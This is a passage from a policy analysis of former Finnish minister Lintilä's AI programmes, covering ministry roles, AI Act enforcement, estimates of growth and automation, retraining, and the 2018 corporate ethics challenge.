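At its last meeting, the steering group hoped to get the data economy programme into the next government's plans. Orpo's government then started a "growth programme for the data economy" under the same Finnish name. According to Valtioneuvosto (2025), a memo that the ministries' joint Digital Office gave the prime minister in September 2025, TEM was responsible for the growth programme within a joint project of three ministries, due to run from October 2024 to October 2026. The programme was probably linked to AI 4.0, since the name and ministry were the same, although the memo does not credit the steering group with the idea.

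Orpo has held roundtable discussions on AI, but the one in June 2025 brought together a minister and senior officials from six ministries. The steering group had wanted a permanent body that also included companies, unions and researchers.

Responsibility for digital policy is still divided among ministries, and each handles AI in its own field. The table shows their main shared and separate duties as of September 2025.

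| Body | Its part in AI and digital policy |
|---|---|
| Ministerial working group on reforming society | Political direction across ministries |
| Digital Office | Coordination between ministries and follow-up of the national digital strategy |
| Economic Affairs and Employment | The AI Act, EU initiatives affecting companies, technology and innovation policy |
| Finance | AI in public administration |
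| Transport and Communications | Other digital and data regulation, the data economy, networks |

The Digital Office thought these structures worked reasonably well and that the main problem was a lack of staff and money. Apart from two full-time positions in the joint project, ministries had to manage AI work within their existing budgets. After comparing arrangements in other countries, the office proposed a national AI adviser for January 2026 to March 2027. The adviser would support ministers and represent Finland abroad, but would have no power over the ministries. The office warned that one person could have only a limited effect.

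TEM continued to lead Finland's implementation of the AI Act. In April 2024 Wille Rydman, then Minister of Economic Affairs, appointed a working group from eight ministries, with a term until June 2026. Its task, set out in Työ- ja elinkeinoministeriö's *EU:n tekoälyasetuksen kansallisen toimeenpanon työryhmän asettaminen* (2024), was to propose which authorities should enforce the act and what new legislation Finland needed. The regulation applies directly in every member state, but each country must choose its own supervisors and set penalties.

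The ministry chose to divide supervision among existing authorities instead of creating a new one. In January 2025, the technology industry association Teknologiateollisuus supported this choice in its response to the draft law, *Lausunto* (2025). It called the arrangement the best of the available options because Finland had no established system for supervising AI and could build on its system for supervising other products.

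A further government bill, *Hallituksen esitys eduskunnalle laiksi eräiden tekoälyjärjestelmien valvonnasta annetun lain muuttamiseksi*, would amend the resulting act on the supervision of certain AI systems to make Traficom, the transport and communications agency, responsible for a regulatory sandbox for testing AI systems. The AI Act requires every member state to provide access to one. Finland pressed for workable rules on testing in 2022, and it now has to show that it can run a sandbox without the heavy procedures it had warned against.

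## What Lintilä said about the benefits and risks of AI

As minister, Lintilä presented AI mainly as a way for a small country to become more productive. The risks he named were mostly about work, and he left it to his steering group to address them. The best evidence of his views is two articles he signed in The European Files, a magazine about EU policy. He also made short statements to journalists between 2017 and 2020. Officials often draft such texts for ministers, so these sources show the position he was willing to defend, but not necessarily his private opinion.

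Neither article is dated, but their contents place both in his first term. In *Artificial intelligence will enable a smarter and cleaner Europe*, Lintilä wrote that he had set up a task force whose first actions would be ready by the end of September 2017, so he must have written it between 18 May, when he appointed the steering group, and that September. *The Finnish initiative on AI startups* gives investment figures for 2017, mentions Business Finland's AI programme and refers to a key project of "Finland's current government", which places it between early 2018 and spring 2019.

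### Why Finland should apply AI

Lintilä's central aim was for Finland to lead in using AI, mainly because the country is small. According to the World Economic Forum (2019), he said Finland would never have the resources to compete with China and the United States in developing the technology, but could become a leader in practical applications.

His other reason, which he gave in 2018, was that an early start would let Finland get more out of AI. Computer Weekly's *Finnish government backs national AI development strategy* also quotes him as saying that the most successful countries and municipalities would be those best able to apply it. He added that AI could change people's lives more than any other invention, even within five years, a prediction too vague to check.

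In the 2017 article, he expected AI to help manufacturers use less energy and raw material, which he connected to climate policy. He expected a bigger effect on services, where AI would automate clearly defined office and customer-service tasks. He also saw "massive potential" for efficiency in the public sector. In healthcare, for example, he said AI could analyse all medical data in seconds and make diagnoses more accurate, according to Nordic Labour Journal's *Finland wants to teach the world more about AI*.

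In the startups article, Lintilä wrote that making existing processes more efficient was not enough, and that Europe also needed companies "born in the AI era" whose business models might disrupt whole industries. He thought Finland was well placed for this. It ranked first in Europe for venture capital investment as a share of GDP in 2013–2017, and its young companies attracted 208 million euros from abroad in 2017, ten times as much as in 2010. The government's role was to provide funding, a residence permit for foreign founders, and training, starting with algorithmic thinking in schools from the age of six. The article does not discuss risks to workers or the public.

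The addition about new companies matters because critics have since attacked the narrower aim of adopting AI. The state research centre VTT, whose head sat on Lintilä's first steering group, argues in *The only way that AI can provide a new source of wealth* that adoption should not be a strategic goal. It says adoption gives no lasting advantage because companies elsewhere will get the same small efficiency gains from the same tools.

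According to the IMF, a quarter of Finnish companies with ten or more employees used at least one AI technology in 2024, nearly double the share a year earlier and among the highest in Europe. The public innovation fund Sitra concluded in *Finland can capture a significant share of AI-driven growth* (2026) that this lead had not yet produced enough economic growth. Sitra argued that adopting AI is not enough if others control the computing capacity and the data.

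This does not prove Lintilä's aim was wrong. The IMF's measure does not distinguish between a company that uses one AI tool and one that has rebuilt its business around AI, and many other things affect growth. But leading in adoption has not been enough so far, and his article on startups had already pointed to part of the reason.

### The estimate that AI could double growth

In the 2017 article, Lintilä cited a study by the consultancies Accenture and Frontier Economics, which found that effective use of AI could double growth in real value added in many EU countries. Value added is what a business produces minus the goods and services it buys to produce it. Its total across the economy is close to GDP.

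The estimate compares a baseline scenario with one in which countries use AI effectively, so it shows a possible gain but not how likely that gain is. Lintilä did not mention the method, the period or the countries.

Doubling the growth rate is also different from doubling the economy, though the gain would still be very large. An economy that grew by 3 percent a year instead of 1.5 percent would be about 34 percent larger after ten years, rather than 16 percent. Accenture sells advice on adopting new technology, which is a reason to treat its figure with some caution.

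Other estimates from the same years used different measures, so they cannot confirm the growth-rate estimate or each other. Pekka Soini, the head of Business Finland, told Computer Weekly that AI and the platform economy would contribute 30 percent to Finland's GDP in 2030. *Digitally advanced EU states to discuss use of artificial intelligence* (The Nomad Today, 2020) included an estimate that AI would raise the EU's total output by one-fifth by 2030.

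The programme's own experts were more careful. In *Tekoälyajan työ*, its report on work, Soininvaara's sub-group noted that productivity growth had slowed across the industrial countries since 2000 despite digitalisation (Koski and Husso 2018). AI was still too new to have had much effect on national productivity. The sub-group expected large gains only after companies had also changed how they organised work, which takes time and investment in skills.

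### Tasks, jobs and the 25 to 40 percent

Lintilä also wrote in 2017, without giving a source, that between 25 and 40 percent of existing tasks, "not jobs", could already be automated.

The distinction matters because most jobs combine many tasks. If the tasks that machines can do are spread evenly, every job changes and none disappears. If they are concentrated in a few occupations, those occupations may disappear almost completely. Lintilä's figure is consistent with either case. It also covers only what was technically possible, and companies may not automate a task if it costs too much or means reorganising the whole business.

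Koski and Husso show how much such estimates depend on what researchers count. Frey and Osborne started the debate in 2013 by rating whole occupations in the United States, and Pajarinen and Rouvinen did the same for Finland. Two later studies for the OECD, by Arntz and colleagues and by Nedelkoska and Quintini, used an international survey of adults to examine the tasks within jobs. The consultancy McKinsey counted separate work activities.

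| Study | What it counted | What machines could take over |
|---|---|---|
| Frey and Osborne, 2013 | Occupations in the United States | Up to 47 percent of employment within 20 years |
| Pajarinen and Rouvinen, 2014 | Occupations in Finland | One-third of employment |
| Arntz and colleagues, 2016 | Tasks within jobs in 21 countries | 9 percent of employment, and under 7 percent in Finland |
| McKinsey, 2017 | Work activities | About half of activities, but only 5 percent of whole occupations |
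| Nedelkoska and Quintini, 2018 | Tasks within jobs in 32 countries | 14 percent of jobs at high risk, and about a third at medium risk |

McKinsey's figure for activities is the closest match to Lintilä's, which is lower. The sub-group concluded that automation would probably eliminate few occupations completely but would replace human work in many tasks. All these estimates predate today's general-purpose language models, so they show what people expected at the time but are a poor guide to what AI can do in 2026.

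### Work, retraining and welfare

Lintilä raised the risks to workers by asking how AI would change the content and amount of work, how it would change education and the need for retraining, and what it would mean for welfare systems. He wrote that he had set up the task force to find answers.

Soininvaara's sub-group gave the fullest account of the benefits and risks of AI. Its 20 members included economists, officials and people from trade unions and employers' organisations. They took part as individual experts, and the recommendations needed only a majority, so the report cannot be read as the view of Lintilä or of every member.

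The sub-group expected Finland to lose fewer jobs than many other countries. About 9 percent of Finnish jobs in 2015 consisted of routine tasks that were easy to automate, compared with about 30 percent in Germany. The sub-group also cited McKinsey, which estimated that AI would eliminate about 15 percent of Finnish jobs by 2030 and said Finland should prepare to retrain a million people.

In his introduction, Soininvaara wrote that Finland had lost jobs faster than this in earlier decades. Most of those workers had moved to better-paid jobs, but many people who lost their occupation to AI might have to accept lower pay. He named structural unemployment and growing inequality as the main threats, and thought the Nordic welfare state was better prepared for them than the United States.

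The sub-group's main proposal was that Finland create a training account or voucher for everyone of working age, including entrepreneurs and the unemployed. The state, employers and workers would pay for it. By 2019 the steering group was recommending only a study of whether Finland could do this.

The chapter on ethics accepts that new technology normally destroys some jobs in a market economy. But it argues that when the state deliberately promotes AI, the state owes special support to the people who lose out, because their taxes helped pay for the promotion. This argument applies directly to Lintilä's programme, which promoted AI with public money and offered these people mainly training. The sub-group's mandate did not include proposals on social policy, so Lintilä's question about welfare got only a partial answer.

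Lintilä wrote about training in the startups article, mostly as a way to supply companies with skilled staff. In opposition, he has criticised Orpo's government over lifelong learning.

### The ethics challenge

In June 2020, before a meeting of digitally advanced EU countries, Lintilä said that international competition required "a responsible environment" for "people-oriented innovations and investments", according to The Nomad Today. He treated responsibility as a way to help Finland compete, an idea that the ethics sub-group of his first programme had also worked on.

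In October 2018 the sub-group challenged companies to write their own ethical principles for AI and published materials to help them start. The software company Digia was among the companies that later published their principles.

The final report from the Ministry of Economic Affairs and Employment lists 67 organisations that had accepted the challenge by 11 March 2019. The text refers to "more than 66 companies", but the list also includes the Tax Administration, the benefits agency Kela, the City of Espoo and several associations. Five of the ten members of the sub-group that designed the challenge, including the chair, worked for companies on the list, but most of the early support came from other organisations.

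A little over three months after the launch, the companies were surveyed about what had changed. All that replied had begun to write principles, and many planned to apply them abroad too. The steering group concluded that the challenge had affected international operations, but plans are weak evidence of that. The report also does not give the number of replies, and companies that had done nothing had little reason to reply.

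Soininvaara's sub-group argued for letting companies write their own rules partly because new technology often has unexpected effects, so it can be sensible to revise the law only after people have some experience with the technology. It also thought that a company's values could affect the worth of its brand, which gives the company a reason to take ethics seriously. The steering group added that uncertainty about laws and principles was slowing the use of AI in Finland, and that clear rules would increase trust and growth.

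The main weakness of self-regulation is enforcement. A company that writes its own principles can also interpret them, and concern for its brand only restrains it if customers find out what it has done. The steering group wanted industry associations to promote and supervise self-regulation, but their members are the companies they would be supervising. There seems to be no published study of whether the companies that took up the challenge kept to their principles.

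Both groups recognised that self-regulation had limits. Soininvaara's sub-group wrote that companies, experts and politicians should not define a good AI society on their own. It added that the EU's data protection regulation had shown that the law could bind even global platforms. The steering group recommended a national ethics council for technology and a ministry responsible for the subject. The AI Act has since set binding requirements for high-risk uses, so in those areas a company's principles now supplement the law.

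*Sähköä ja alkemiaa*, a study of online articles by the public broadcaster Yle, found that the people who explained AI in them were most often men working in business and industry. The futures they described rarely challenged the existing economic order. These findings support the steering group's complaint that experts dominated the debate and that civil society needed a larger part in it, although the study covers journalism and not the ethics challenge.

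The think tank interface credits Finland with ethical policy frameworks that set standards across Europe. But its study of AI specialists, *Decoupling Infrastructure and Talent* (Pal and Schneider, 2026), describes this leadership as "necessary but insufficient" and finds that Finland has a modest pool of AI talent compared with France and Germany.

### Advanced AI and loss of control

Lintilä's two articles and the statements quoted above do not mention people losing control of AI, its use to cause a catastrophe, or the safety of advanced systems. The June 2020 article in The Nomad Today does refer to "reliable and safe AI", but the phrase comes from his ministry's press release.

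The final report from the steering group of his first programme mentions related dangers, including autonomous weapons, disinformation, attempts to influence how people vote and the possible use of an AI-controlled drone to cause an air crash. It also warns that unemployment could lead to social unrest if society adapts too slowly. It does not discuss AI systems that escape human control.

One possible reason appears in an appendix to the 2018 report on work, which states that general-purpose AI close to the human level was not in sight "even in the medium term". Progress since then has made that judgement out of date. The judgement was the sub-group's, and there is no evidence that Lintilä shared it.

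Lintilä took part in a parliamentary debate on AI on 17 September 2024. In a prepared speech published in advance, another member, Timo Harakka (2024), asked whether AI needed regulation and, if so, what kind, and suggested that it could transform the economy, nature and even what it means to be human. According to the opening speech, seven of the world's richest countries had all valued AI mainly for making the economy more efficient, and none had chosen ending hunger and poverty. Lintilä was the first to reply, according to the minutes of the Eduskunta (2024). He therefore spoke about AI again after the statements he made as minister. Those statements do not mention advanced systems, but this does not establish what he thinks about them.

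His party's more recent position is close to what he said as minister. In spring 2026 a draft Centre Party statement, Keskusta's *Kaikki suomalaiset on pidettävä mukana tekoälykehityksessä* (2026), called on Finland to wake up to both the opportunities and threats of AI. As an example of the benefits, it cited the small municipality of Konnevesi, where AI had cut the processing time for private road grants from months to a few days.
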